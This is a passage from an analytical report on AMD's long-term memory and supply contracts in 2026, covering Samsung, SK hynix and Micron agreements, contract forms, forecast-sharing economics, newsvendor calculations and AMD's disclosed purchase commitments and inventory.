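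The second is server memory. Samsung and AMD would align on advanced DRAM for the Venice server processor and work on DDR5 memory for systems built on Helios. AMD needs more than an HBM contract because each Helios rack contains CPUs with their own memory as well as accelerators with HBM.

The third is only a promise to discuss foundry work.

The release doesn't give any volumes, prices or contract length. If Samsung delivered less HBM4 than AMD hoped for, or AMD bought more from SK hynix, neither company would owe the other anything under the terms in the release.

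AMD had probably placed binding orders for HBM before the ceremony. It began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. HBM takes six months to make, and packaging and assembling the accelerator takes another two, so the memory maker would have had to start the wafers for those first shipments between November 2025 and January 2026. Much of the memorandum therefore seems to have confirmed an arrangement already under way. It may have mattered mainly for later volumes and for telling investors that AMD had a memory supplier.

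### Su's meetings in October

When Su returned to Seoul on 7 October, she said AMD had no choice but to rely on the Korean supply chain, according to 헤럴드경제. On the same tour, she said that "memory is overall supply-constrained", MarketWatch reported.

She met Jun again at Samsung. Kim, who had explained Samsung's contract terms to investors in July, was one of the two executives who greeted her at the door. AMD brought Joseph Macri, a chief technology officer, and Jack Huynh, who runs its computing and graphics business. Kim's presence and the foundry chief's reported absence from the dinner suggest that memory supply was a large part of the conversation.

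Neither company announced Su's meeting with Kwak Noh-jung of SK hynix, but several Korean newspapers reported it. 윤 and 임 write that it was the first time the two had met in Korea. Su had not met SK hynix on her March visit. AMD had good reason to talk to more than one memory supplier, because a second qualified supplier would give it more HBM and a better position in price negotiations. The meeting did not produce a contract with SK hynix.

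### Samsung's five-year contracts

According to 董, Kim told analysts in July that Samsung's long-term agreements (LTAs) have a basic term of five years. Each year, the two sides can agree to add another year, so that the contract again covers the next five. For example, a customer that signed for 2026 to 2030 could extend to 2031 after the first year. If either side declined, the contract would expire at the end of its current term.

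Customers also make large prepayments, spread over the life of the contract. Samsung had received about a quarter of the agreed total by July, although confidentiality terms kept it from disclosing the amount. For mainstream products, the contracts set a minimum price, which protects Samsung's investment if the market collapses. Kim did not mention a maximum price that would protect buyers.

Samsung planned to allocate 60% to 70% of its capacity to these contracts and keep the rest free. In July it had finished agreements with its five largest data-center customers and was in the last stage of talks with five others. By 29 October, ten large customers had signed and it was negotiating with ten more. Samsung said its 60% to 70% target for 2030 capacity was now more clearly within reach, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"* (권, 2026). Customers with contracts were asking for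 longer extensions than Samsung had expected, and for more memory in the years they had already booked, but Samsung had little to spare.

AMD may have to compete for that memory with its own customers. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle buy AMD's accelerators, but companies like them also buy large amounts of ordinary server memory. If they reserve most of Samsung's capacity for server memory, less remains for HBM. *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상”* (김, 2026) lists server makers and chip companies among the customers that want contracts, and says demand has spread to mobile, automotive and network companies.

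The five-year term matches the upper end of Su's planning range. Samsung described it publicly a little over two months before her trip, so AMD's longer horizon may partly reflect what its suppliers now require. A buyer that can forecast its needs only two years ahead would have trouble deciding how much to order under a five-year contract.

Samsung is negotiating from a very strong position. Its chip division had sales of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter and an operating margin of 72%. A customer that signs when margins are this high secures supply but may lock in high prices, especially if the contract has a price floor. Buyers that can wait for prices to fall might do better, but AMD would risk not having the memory to finish its accelerators.

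HBM seems to follow a shorter pricing schedule. Samsung said on 29 October 2026 that it had agreed prices for its 2027 HBM and sold all of it (이데일리, *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃*, 2026). Customers were still asking for more. Similarly, SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had completed supply talks with its main customers for 2026, and Micron said that December that it had settled price and volume for all its 2026 HBM. Micron was also discussing multi-year contracts with firmer commitments at that time.

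An LTA could therefore reserve memory capacity for five years while the parties negotiate the price of HBM each year. Samsung's minimum price applies to mainstream products, which may not include HBM. SK hynix and Micron may also offer different terms, so Samsung's terms are only a rough guide to any agreement AMD might have signed with either company.

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. In October Samsung cited market researchers who thought supply would remain tight in 2028. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026) reports that AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said some suppliers expect it to continue through 2030. Suppliers benefit from saying this while they are asking customers to sign long contracts. Investors were less confident, and in early October shares in Samsung and SK hynix were still about 30% below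 their July highs.

### AMD's contracts and who pays for dearer memory

*AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정* (박, 2026) reports that AMD told analysts on 3 November that it had long-term agreements with some of its memory suppliers. This goes further than Su's remarks in October, because a long-term agreement is a supply contract and not just a shared plan. The article doesn't give the contracts' volumes, prices or length, and the Korean verb could mean either that AMD had signed them or was in the process of signing them.

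AMD did not name the suppliers. 박 suggests that Samsung is the largest, based on the two companies' meetings in the spring and Samsung's sizeable HBM4 deliveries. That is a reasonable guess, and AMD could be one of Samsung's ten signed customers or one of the ten still negotiating, but its LTAs could also be with SK hynix or Micron. The LTAs seem likely to cover HBM, because AMD mentioned them in answer to a question about rising HBM costs, but this isn't certain, since AMD also buys ordinary memory.

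In the same answer, AMD said it was discussing with customers, including large cloud companies, how to share the increase. Small price changes matter because each accelerator contains so much memory. If HBM cost $5 more per gigabyte, one MI455X would cost AMD $2,160 more to make, and a Helios rack about $156,000 more. For 100,000 accelerators, the extra cost would be $216 million. If customers paid half, AMD would still have to absorb $108 million or find savings elsewhere.

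So far, the higher costs have had little visible effect on AMD's overall profitability. AMD expected an adjusted gross margin of about 55% in the fourth quarter, after 56% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Accelerators also make up a growing share of AMD's sales, so the small decline may have more than one cause.

Cost sharing would protect AMD best if its agreements with customers lasted as long as its memory contracts. Suppose AMD had promised to buy memory until 2030, but its customers had agreed to share the cost only until 2028. If the market price of memory fell in 2029 below the minimum in AMD's contract, customers could demand cheaper accelerators while AMD still had to pay that minimum.

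## How a forecast becomes a binding commitment

AMD told analysts in November that it had long-term agreements with memory suppliers, but contracts under that name vary greatly in how binding they are. At an investor conference in August 2026, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, compared the memory industry's older long-term agreements to a handshake because they lasted 12 months and did not oblige customers to buy, according to 박 (2026) in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*. Most of Micron's new contracts run to the end of 2030 and have no exit clause.

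A promise binds a buyer more firmly when backing out would cost the buyer more. The table lists the main forms from least to most binding.

| Form | What the buyer pays, and when | What the buyer can cancel | Who loses if the buyer needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forecast | Nothing | Everything | The supplier, on anything it built or bought in advance |
| Capacity reservation | A fee, usually on signing | The purchase, but not the fee | The buyer up to the fee, the supplier beyond it |
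| LTA with fixed volumes | The price of the goods, around delivery | Nothing without breaching the contract | Mainly the buyer, if the supplier pursues its claim |
| Prepayment | Part of the price, sometimes years before delivery | Nothing without putting the money at risk | The buyer, at least up to the sum it prepaid |
| Take-or-pay | The full price of the agreed volume, even for goods it does not take | Nothing until the contract ends | The buyer |
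| Joint investment in a plant | Part of the building cost, before production starts | At most the later instalments | Both, according to their stakes |

### How the terms work

A buyer that reserves capacity pays for a right it may not use. Suppose it pays $5 per unit to reserve 100 units and another $295 for each unit it uses (these prices are invented). If it uses only 60, it loses the $200 it paid to reserve the other 40, and the supplier has to fill that capacity or leave it idle.

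A fixed-volume LTA and a take-or-pay contract both name a quantity for each year, but they differ in what happens when the buyer takes less. Suppose a buyer agrees to 100 units at $300 but takes only 70, and the market price has fallen to $200. Under a fixed-volume LTA, the supplier would usually have to sell the other 30 elsewhere and claim the $100 difference on each, $3,000 in all, which could mean suing one of its best customers. Under take-or-pay, the buyer owes $9,000 for the 30 units and has to find a use for them itself. It could resell ordinary server memory and lose about the same $3,000, but it might lose most of the $9,000 on HBM made for one particular accelerator.

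A prepayment helps the supplier pay for a plant and gives it some security if the customer backs out. Samsung's advances from customers rose 70.4% in the first half of 2026, as Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*. That figure covers all of Samsung Electronics, so memory contracts may not explain the whole increase.

Micron combines fixed volumes, take-or-pay and cash deposits in one contract. It had signed 16 of these agreements by its June results call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). Fourteen of them would bring in about $100 billion over their remaining terms at the lowest volumes and prices they allow. S&P Global (2026) describes that sum as the minimum revenue Micron can enforce. Customers are also putting up $22 billion, about $18 billion in cash and the rest in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay).

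Customers who walk away lose their deposits, according to Fortune (2026). Those who stay get the money back on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the term, and Micron does not count it as an advance on the price, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), so the customer is in effect lending Micron money. If Micron pays no interest and the customer could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $1 billion deposit held for four years costs the customer about $215 million.

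The deposits equal roughly a fifth of the guaranteed revenue, and that share may shrink as Micron returns the money. They would cover only part of what a large customer owed if it defaulted early. For the rest, Micron would depend on the take-or-pay clause and the customer's ability to pay.

A contract can bind volume and price to different degrees. In Micron's largest agreements, the price of existing products can move between a ceiling at the market level of the second quarter of 2026 and a floor that would still give Micron a higher gross margin than at the peak of any earlier boom. The parties have yet to negotiate a premium for future products. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) finds that five years is the usual term at all three big memory makers, with prices generally open to renegotiation every year or half-year. By August, SK hynix had settled contracts with about ten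 customers, with prices, deposits and structure tailored to each.

These contracts now cover a large part of the memory market. Supply-chain sources say the two Korean makers reserve about 70% of their capacity for LTAs and Micron has locked in about 60% (Han, 2026, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*). Micron's own figure in June was much lower, at roughly 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash memory. It may have signed many more contracts over the summer, or the sources may have counted deals still under negotiation. According to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026), AI companies and cloud providers are signing for three to five years, the same range Su gave for AMD's planning.

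Joint investment commits the buyer most because the buyer pays before the plant makes anything. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research into new lithography machines, including EUV. A buyer with money in a supplier's plant loses some of it if the plant is half empty, so it has less reason to exaggerate its needs. The investments AMD announced in Taiwan in May could work this way, depending on how much of the money goes into its partners' factories.

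### Why suppliers discount forecasts

Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, model a manufacturer that depends on a single supplier for a critical part. The manufacturer gives the supplier a forecast and offers a contract. The supplier then decides how much capacity to build, before the manufacturer learns more about demand and places its final order.

A manufacturer gains from giving its supplier a high forecast, even one it doesn't believe. It will have plenty of parts if demand is strong, and the supplier will pay for the idle capacity if demand is weak. A manufacturer with poor prospects would therefore give the same optimistic forecast as one with good prospects, so the supplier learns nothing from it. *Contracting to Assure Supply* is about manufacturing in general, but AMD's talks with TSMC or Samsung about a new fab are a similar situation.

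Economists call such a forecast "cheap talk". *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011) defines the term as communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The supplier can't prove afterwards that the buyer exaggerated, because an honest forecast can also turn out too high. A low forecast is easier to believe, since a buyer has little to gain from understating its needs.

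To make its forecast credible, a buyer has to offer something that a less confident buyer would not want to copy. Suppose two buyers both say they need 100 units, but one really expects to need 100 and the other 60. The supplier asks each to commit to 90 units and pay $20 for every unit it leaves unused. If their private forecasts are right, the confident buyer pays nothing and the other pays $600 for 30 unused units. A flat $600 fee would cost both the same, so the confident buyer can show that its forecast is sincere more cheaply by committing to buy.

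The supplier can also get the buyer to reveal its forecast. *Strategic commitments for an optimal capacity decision under asymmetric forecast information* analyses a reservation contract in which the fee depends on how much capacity the buyer reserves, so the buyer's choice shows how much demand it expects. With an advance purchase, the buyer takes the initiative by placing a firm order before the supplier builds capacity.

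Buyers have a similar problem with suppliers. A supplier could collect reservation fees for 100 units and build only 80, and nobody would notice if demand came to 70. A buyer that pays to reserve capacity therefore needs compensation for late or missing deliveries, or some way to check what the supplier is building.

A buyer has a reason not to exaggerate its forecast, because a supplier that expects enormous demand may charge more. *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain* shows that the buyer's desires for more capacity and a lower price can balance, so that it does best by telling the truth. This works only if the buyer shares its forecast before the supplier has set both capacity and price. AMD may be in that position when it discusses future HBM, but less so for memory whose price it has already agreed.

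### Evidence from chip equipment

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) examined how one of the largest chipmakers dealt with 78 suppliers of its production machines. The study used 3,031 orders collected between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average, and some cost as much as $10 million.

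The chipmaker projected its capacity needs two to five years ahead and updated the projections regularly. It used "soft orders", which it could postpone or cancel, to tell suppliers which machines it expected to need. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Building a machine took longer than that, so a supplier that wanted to deliver on time had to start work with only a soft order.

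Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm. Suppliers responded to unreliable forecasts by delivering later. When the chipmaker moved an order's delivery date, the expected wait after the firm order grew by about a quarter of a month for each month of the change. Frequent cancellations also led to longer waits, much more so when demand for equipment exceeded supply. The chipmaker retaliated by cancelling more orders with suppliers that had delivered late.

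The cancellation rate probably overstates how much the chipmaker exaggerated. Chip demand slumped in 2001, so even honest forecasts made a year earlier would have led to cancellations. The link between past cancellations and later delays is stronger evidence, although it comes from observed orders rather than an experiment. The chipmaker was its suppliers' most important customer and could insist on unusually loose terms. AMD has less power over TSMC, which has bigger customers, so it would probably have to commit earlier.

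*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, by Cohen, Ho and colleagues, estimates the costs that made equipment makers so reluctant to start early. The suppliers acted as if a cancellation cost them about twice as much as a delay, and holding inventory about three times as much as a delay. It therefore made sense for them to wait for a firm order, even though waiting made the machines late.

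A long relationship can lead a customer to forecast more honestly without a contract. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) finds that this is more likely when the industry is stable, both companies value the relationship and the supplier can easily detect exaggeration. AMD has worked with TSMC and SK hynix for many years, but the AI chip market is unstable. If AMD orders less in 2029 than it predicted in 2026, its suppliers will have trouble telling whether it exaggerated or made an honest mistake.

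### How much to commit

A buyer that is ready to commit still has to choose a quantity. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The answer depends on two costs. Cu is the margin the buyer loses for each unit it is short, and Co is the cost of each unit it has committed to and cannot use. The best commitment, Q, satisfies

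P(demand ≤ Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

This is because one more unit in the commitment saves the buyer Cu if demand is high enough to use it, and costs Co otherwise. Adding the unit makes sense as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by Cu, is greater than the chance of not needing it, multiplied by Co. The two amounts are equal at Q.

A hypothetical buyer expects to need 100 units, with normally distributed demand. Each unit short costs $50 (Cu) and each unit left over costs $20 (Co), so the buyer should commit to enough units to cover demand with a probability of 50/70, or about 71%. That point lies 0.566 standard deviations above the mean. One year ahead, with a standard deviation of 15, the best commitment is 100 + 0.566 × 15, or about 108 units. Four years ahead, the forecast is less certain, and with a standard deviation of 40 the best commitment is about 123 units.

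If the costs are the other way round, the ratio falls to 29% and the best commitment lies below the mean.

| Costs per unit | One year ahead (standard deviation 15) | Four years ahead (standard deviation 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Short $50, unused $20 | 108 | 123 |
| Short $20, unused $50 | 92 | 77 |

A longer horizon can raise or lower a buyer's commitment even if expected demand stays the same, because the added uncertainty makes both large shortages and large surpluses more likely. A buyer that loses more from shortages commits to more, and one that loses more from surpluses commits to less. If the two losses are equal, the best commitment is 100 at either horizon.

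Even with the best commitment, the buyer's expected loss from shortages and surpluses rises from about $357 one year ahead to about $952 four years ahead. Being able to wait three years before deciding would save the buyer about $595 on average, so it should pay no more than that for the option to wait.

AMD's gross margin roughly indicates which row is closer to its situation. In the third quarter of 2026, about $56 of every $100 in sales was gross margin and $44 was the cost of the products. If unsold products were worthless, Cu would be 56 and Co 44, for a ratio of 56%. AMD should then commit to slightly more than it expects to sell, rising from about 102 to 106 in the example as the horizon lengthens. The ratio may be higher for a single part such as HBM, because a shortage can cost AMD the margin on a whole accelerator, while unused HBM costs it only the price of the memory if it can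 still cancel or reuse the other parts.

The rule assumes that Co, the loss on each unsold unit, stays the same however many units the buyer has left over. In a slump, other companies would be trying to sell the same parts, so the resale value would drop just when AMD had the most to sell. AMD should therefore commit to somewhat less than the simple formula suggests. The spread of demand four years ahead is also a guess, especially for a product as new as a rack-sized AI system.

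Co depends on the form of the contract. If the invented buyer could reserve capacity four years ahead and give it up for a fee of $5 per unit, the ratio would be 50/55, or 91%, and the buyer should reserve about 153 units. With an unsecured forecast, Co is zero and the ratio is 100%, so the formula sets no upper limit on what the buyer should ask for. This is the simplest form of Cachon and Lariviere's problem of the exaggerated forecast.

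Suppliers make the same calculation with their own costs. Suppose the supplier loses $50 on each unit of idle capacity but only $20 on each sale it misses. It would want to build 92 units one year ahead and 77 four years ahead, while the buyer, using the same forecast, would want 108 and 123. The gap grows from about 17 units to 45. A take-or-pay clause narrows the gap because the buyer pays for unused units, so the supplier can safely build more and the buyer has reason to ask for fewer.

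### Keeping the later years adjustable

A buyer can limit its exposure with a rolling plan, committing firmly to the near years while keeping the option to change later ones. The hypothetical buyer below expects to need 100 units in each of the next five years but commits to a smaller share the further away the year is. The last column shows the units it would have left over if demand fell to 50 a year right after it signed.

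| Year | Forecast | Firm commitment | Unused if demand is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 80 |

At $20 per unused unit, the buyer would lose $1,600. If it had committed to all 500 units, it would have 250 left over and lose $5,000.

Each year the buyer updates the plan. If demand still looks strong after the first year, the buyer raises the commitment for year 2 from 80 to 100, for year 3 from 50 to 80, and so on, and adds a forecast for year 6. If demand has weakened, the buyer leaves the existing commitments unchanged and adds nothing. This way, it never has to commit to a whole year's supply based only on a four-year-old forecast.

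The supplier bears the risk that the buyer avoids. A memory maker that needs more than three years to bring a new fab into production has to decide now whether to build for year 4, when the buyer has committed to only 20 units. If it builds for 100, it has no guarantee for the other 80. It might ask for a higher price, a reservation fee for the uncommitted part, or a longer firm period. A packager that can add equipment in little more than a year needs much less protection, because the buyer's commitments for the first two years cover most of the period it has to plan for.

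Samsung's "rolling" contracts are much stricter than the plan in the table because a customer that declines the yearly extension must still buy the volumes for the years it has already signed for. At 100 firm units a year, a customer that declined after the first year would still have to buy 400 units over the four remaining years.

The customer might still have some choice over the product. Reserving capacity without naming the exact product would protect AMD if it misjudged which memory it would need, but not if it needed less memory overall.

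## What AMD has committed so far

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, a quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator, lists $30.3 billion in binding spending commitments as of 27 June 2026. Of this, $17.4 billion was due in the next six months and only $4.6 billion in 2029 or later. AMD therefore had obligations three to five years ahead, but they were small compared with what it was already buying, and some were probably not for chips.

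According to OpenCapital, a website that compiles figures from company filings, the total rose from $3.9 billion in mid-2024 to $9.4 billion in mid-2025 and $12.1 billion in September 2025. It more than tripled in the year to June 2026, while AMD's quarterly revenue grew by 50%.

The March figures in the table come from AMD's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). AMD does not list prepayments to suppliers separately, so the table shows the broader balance-sheet line that would include short-term prepayments. Both dates are before Su's October tour and the memory agreements that AMD mentioned in November.

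| $ million | 28 March 2026 | 27 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments due in the rest of 2026 | 18,342 | 17,386 | −956 |
| Due in 2027 | 2,721 | 5,474 | +2,753 |
| Due in 2028 | 1,934 | 2,851 | +917 |
| Due in 2029 | 1,930 | 2,528 | +598 |
| Due in 2030 | 727 | 1,471 | +744 |
| Due in 2031 or later | 8 | 566 | +558 |
| Total commitments | 25,662 | 30,276 | +4,614 |
| Prepaid expenses and other current assets | 2,201 | 2,662 | +461 |
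| Inventory | 8,045 | 8,468 | +423 |

### What the commitments include and leave out

AMD says the commitments are mainly obligations to buy wafers, substrates and components, along with multi-year contracts for cloud computing capacity, software and technology licenses. It made them through purchase orders it cannot cancel and contracts with minimum amounts, and it would face significant penalties for backing out. AMD also works with suppliers on the timing of payments and deliveries, so a payment due in 2027 could move to 2028, but AMD would still owe it.

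The cloud contracts are less binding, because AMD's commitment shrinks if a cloud provider reduces or ends the arrangement or sells the capacity to someone else. AMD expects to use the capacity itself or pass it on to third parties. It doesn't say how much of the $30.3 billion is for cloud computing or how much it owes to any one supplier, so outsiders can't tell from the table how many wafers or memory stacks it has to buy.

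AMD counts unpaid bills for delivered goods separately, as accounts payable. These rose from $3.0 billion in March to $5.4 billion in June. The accounts don't include orders that AMD can cancel for free, or forecasts.

The table may also leave out some of AMD's commitments under long-term contracts without fixed prices. American accounting rules require companies to disclose the fixed and determinable portion of a long-term purchase obligation. Suppose AMD agreed to buy 100 million gigabytes of memory a year at a minimum of $5 per gigabyte, but expected to pay $12. It might disclose $500 million a year when it expected to spend $1.2 billion. If the contract set a volume but no minimum price, it might disclose nothing. Because memory makers usually renegotiate prices every year or half-year, AMD could have committed to more than the table shows.

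### How much falls in years three to five

AMD reports commitments by financial year, which roughly matches the calendar year. Counting from the end of June requires splitting 2027 and 2028, most simply by assuming that payments are spread evenly through each year. On that basis, 66% of the total fell due within one year and 80% within two. Years three to five, from mid-2028 to mid-2031, accounted for 18% to 20%, depending on how much of the last line falls in early 2031.

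By the same calculation, 74% of commitments at the end of March fell within one year, 84% within two and 16% in years three to five. The later years' share was growing before Su spoke in October. Commitments for 2028 and beyond rose by 61% in three months, from $4.6 billion to $7.4 billion, while total commitments rose by 18%.

That increase would be good evidence of longer supply planning if it were mostly for chips, but the part that AMD had already committed by March appears to be mostly for something else. At that point, AMD owed $1,934 million for 2028 and $1,930 million for 2029. A company that expects to grow fast would be unlikely to order nearly the same value of wafers in both years, whereas fixed annual fees for cloud capacity or licenses would produce this pattern. The amounts that AMD added in the second quarter vary more from year to year, and some could be for memory or substrates.

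Even if all the committed money were for chips, it would cover little of what AMD expects to need. AMD's cost of sales was $9.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter results and fourth-quarter forecast imply about $13.5 billion more. In the next table, the 2026 total of $23.2 billion grows by 35% a year, the revenue growth target that Su repeated to shareholders in AMD's *2025 Annual Report*.

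| Year | Estimated cost of sales | Commitments in June 2026 | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $31.3 billion | $5.5 billion | 17% |
| 2028 | $42.3 billion | $2.9 billion | 7% |
| 2029 | $57.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 4% |
| 2030 | $77.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 2% |

The shares are probably too high for 2027, since AMD now expects to grow much faster than 35% that year. Counting the open-priced contracts would raise the shares, but those contracts would have to be very large to change the conclusion. As of June, AMD had few legal obligations for supply three to five years ahead.

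AMD seems to increase its purchase commitments for each year as that year approaches. Its commitments for 2027 doubled between March and June. AMD may have arranged far more supply for 2028 than it has committed to buy, because a foundry can reserve capacity for a regular customer based on a forecast and take firm orders later.

AMD has at least one manufacturing agreement that is as long as Su's range of three to five years. In October 2025, it sold the server-building business it had acquired when it bought ZT Systems to Sanmina, an American electronics manufacturer. It also signed a manufacturing services agreement with Sanmina that has an initial term of five years. The filings don't include a minimum volume.

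AMD's customers had given it very little binding long-term business in return. In June, AMD had only $222 million of revenue still to come from contracts with an original length of more than a year. That figure excludes shorter orders, through which AMD sells most of its chips. The multi-year agreements with OpenAI and Meta that Su describes in the annual report can account for very little of the $222 million. With so little revenue guaranteed in the later years, AMD has good reason to delay its own commitments for those years.

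### Prepayments to suppliers

AMD's accounts give only a rough upper limit on its prepayments to suppliers. Prepaid expenses and other current assets came to $2.7 billion in June, including a $100 million loan to a packaging company in which AMD has a stake. Other non-current assets, which would include longer prepayments, came to $7.9 billion, of which about $3.9 billion was investments and money due from the Sanmina sale. Excluding the loan, the investments and the Sanmina money leaves at most $6.6 billion. That remainder probably also includes leased buildings and software licenses, so the prepayments are likely to be well below $6.6 billion.

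AMD's cash-flow statement shows the trend more clearly. The company put a net $991 million into prepaid expenses and other assets in the first half of 2026, up from $377 million a year earlier. Supplier prepayments could explain some of the increase. If AMD's memory agreements require deposits as large as those Micron's customers pay, prepaid expenses and other assets should grow noticeably in later reports.

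### Longer obligations for data centers

AMD's data center leases run much longer than most of its purchase commitments. As of June, it had signed $4.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers, with terms of 6 to 11 years. It then signed another $9.5 billion of data center leases that are due to start in 2027 and 2028 and run for up to 16 years. These leases total $14 billion, about three times AMD's purchase commitments for 2029 and beyond.

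AMD has also guaranteed some commercial partners' data center leases for up to 15 years. AMD may have to pay if a partner defaults, and its maximum exposure in June was $4.1 billion. It sometimes receives warrants (rights to buy the partner's shares) in exchange.

None of this secures wafers or memory stacks. It may help AMD sell accelerators, because customers can't install them without a building and power. AMD doesn't disclose in its filings who will use the leased space. A leased data center also leaves AMD dependent on AI demand for much longer than its chip orders do. AMD could stop ordering wafers within a year or so, but would still owe rent in the late 2030s.

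### The $10 billion and the "tens of billions"

In May 2026, Su pledged to invest $10 billion in Taiwan, mainly in packaging, substrates and rack-sized systems. She repeated the pledge in Taipei in October, according to MarketWatch. It is more specific than the other sum from her tour. The investment is meant to provide enough capacity through 2029, but AMD has not published a schedule for the spending.

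AMD called the $10 billion an investment, so it should mean money for plants, equipment or shares in suppliers, not ordinary purchases of packages and substrates. If so, the amount is plausible. Spread from May 2026 to the end of 2029, it would come to about $2.7 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, AMD spent $1.2 billion on property and equipment and $0.8 billion on long-term investments worldwide, or about $4.1 billion at an annual rate. Spending in Taiwan would equal two-thirds of that, so AMD would have to invest more overall or cut back elsewhere.

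If purchases counted toward the pledge, AMD could keep it easily. Its cost of sales in the first half was almost $10 billion, and much of that must already have gone to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips.

The "tens of billions" that Su mentioned in Seoul covers the whole supply chain and is much vaguer than the $10 billion for Taiwan. MarketWatch used the phrase in its headline, but the only sum in the article is the Taiwan figure. There is no period or breakdown by country, and it is unclear whether the total includes the $10 billion. "Tens of billions" should mean at least $20 billion. If all of that were capital investment over five years, it would come to $4 billion a year, about as much as AMD now invests in total. If it includes purchases, AMD will spend that much on its products in about a year anyway. The figure probably combines investment and purchases.

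AMD's accounts don't list either sum as such. The closest thing to a binding version is the investment commitments of up to $5 billion that AMD made after 27 June. It expects to make these investments through 2028, subject to certain conditions. AMD discloses them right after its holdings in private companies, so they are more likely to be for shares than for factories. It doesn't name the recipients, which could be suppliers, customers or neither.

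AMD has some money available for such plans. It held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its operations brought in $5.3 billion over six months. In May, the month of the Taiwan announcement, it replaced a $3 billion credit line with a $5 billion one, which it had not used by the end of June.

### Which years AMD had planned for

In the summer of 2026, Su said AMD had planned capacity for significant growth in 2027 and 2028, but that growth in 2029 and 2030 depended on the wider industry building at a similar pace. This is more informative than the October remark because it shows which years AMD thought it had arranged and which it could not arrange alone.

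On AMD's August results call, executives said that the supply chain had prepared in advance and could support high growth in server CPUs in 2027, according to an AI-translated summary in Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But at the end of June, AMD's binding commitments for 2027 across all its products totaled only $5.5 billion. "Planned" capacity was evidently what suppliers expected to provide and AMD expected to order, and AMD had not yet bought most of it.

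Three to five years from October 2026 is late 2029 to late 2031, so Su's longer horizon mainly covers the years she had called conditional a few months earlier. The two statements are consistent if AMD had settled its plans through 2028 by the summer and went to Taipei and Seoul partly to influence what suppliers would build for 2029 and after. This is likely, given how long it takes to build a fab.

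A less flattering reading is that little changed between the summer and October. Su may have described the same uncertain years to reporters as a planning horizon because it sounds more deliberate. She also uses the range for other purposes, such as AMD's financial targets. On 5 November, after AMD's shares had fallen 17% in a day, she defined the long term as three to five years and beyond, according to *AMD's Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being "Short-Sighted" About AI* (Ehsan, 2026). The phrase may be partly habit, and it would be a mistake to read it as the exact term of AMD's supply plans.

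### Why inventory rose

Ehsan wrote in November that AMD's inventory had grown by 35% and would become a risk if customers' orders slipped. He doesn't say when that growth began. AMD's inventory in September 2026 would be about $10.7 billion if he measured from the end of 2025, $11.4 billion if he measured from June 2026, and $9.9 billion if he measured from September 2025, when AMD held about $7.3 billion.

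The reassuring interpretation of AMD's September inventory is that the company was gathering parts for Helios. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) reports that AMD was increasing Helios production in the fourth quarter. An accelerator takes about six months from the first wafer to a finished server, so many of the parts for systems shipping in December would already have been in inventory in September. Parts that arrive early also stay in inventory until the scarcest ones arrive.

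One worry is that AMD was building up stock faster than it could sell it. One check is how long the inventory would last at the next quarter's rate of sales, as shown in the table. The calculation uses AMD's actual cost of sales for the second quarter and estimates the cost for the third and fourth from revenue and gross margin. The fourth-quarter figure relies on AMD's forecast of $17 billion in revenue.

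| Date | Inventory | Cost of next quarter's sales | Days it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.0 billion | $5.1 billion | 144 |
| June 2026 | $8.5 billion | $5.9 billion | 131 |
| September 2026, if up 35% on a year earlier | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | 117 |
| September 2026, if up 35% on December | $10.7 billion | $7.7 billion | 127 |
| September 2026, if up 35% on June | $11.4 billion | $7.7 billion | 136 |

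All three estimates for September are near or below the June level, so AMD's inventory was normal for the sales it forecast. If fourth-quarter sales only matched the third quarter's, the same inventory would last 153 to 177 days, which would be too long.

AMD had also planned for the increase. In June it had $17.4 billion of commitments due by the end of the year, about $3.9 billion more than its estimated cost of sales for the same six months. Some of the difference was for cloud services and licenses, but AMD had clearly ordered more than it expected to sell in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded analysts' expectations, so a sales shortfall probably didn't cause the extra stock.

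In the second quarter, work in process (partly made products) rose by $517 million to $5.3 billion, while finished goods fell by $288 million to $2.3 billion. This also suggests that AMD was not accumulating unsold products, which would normally increase finished goods.

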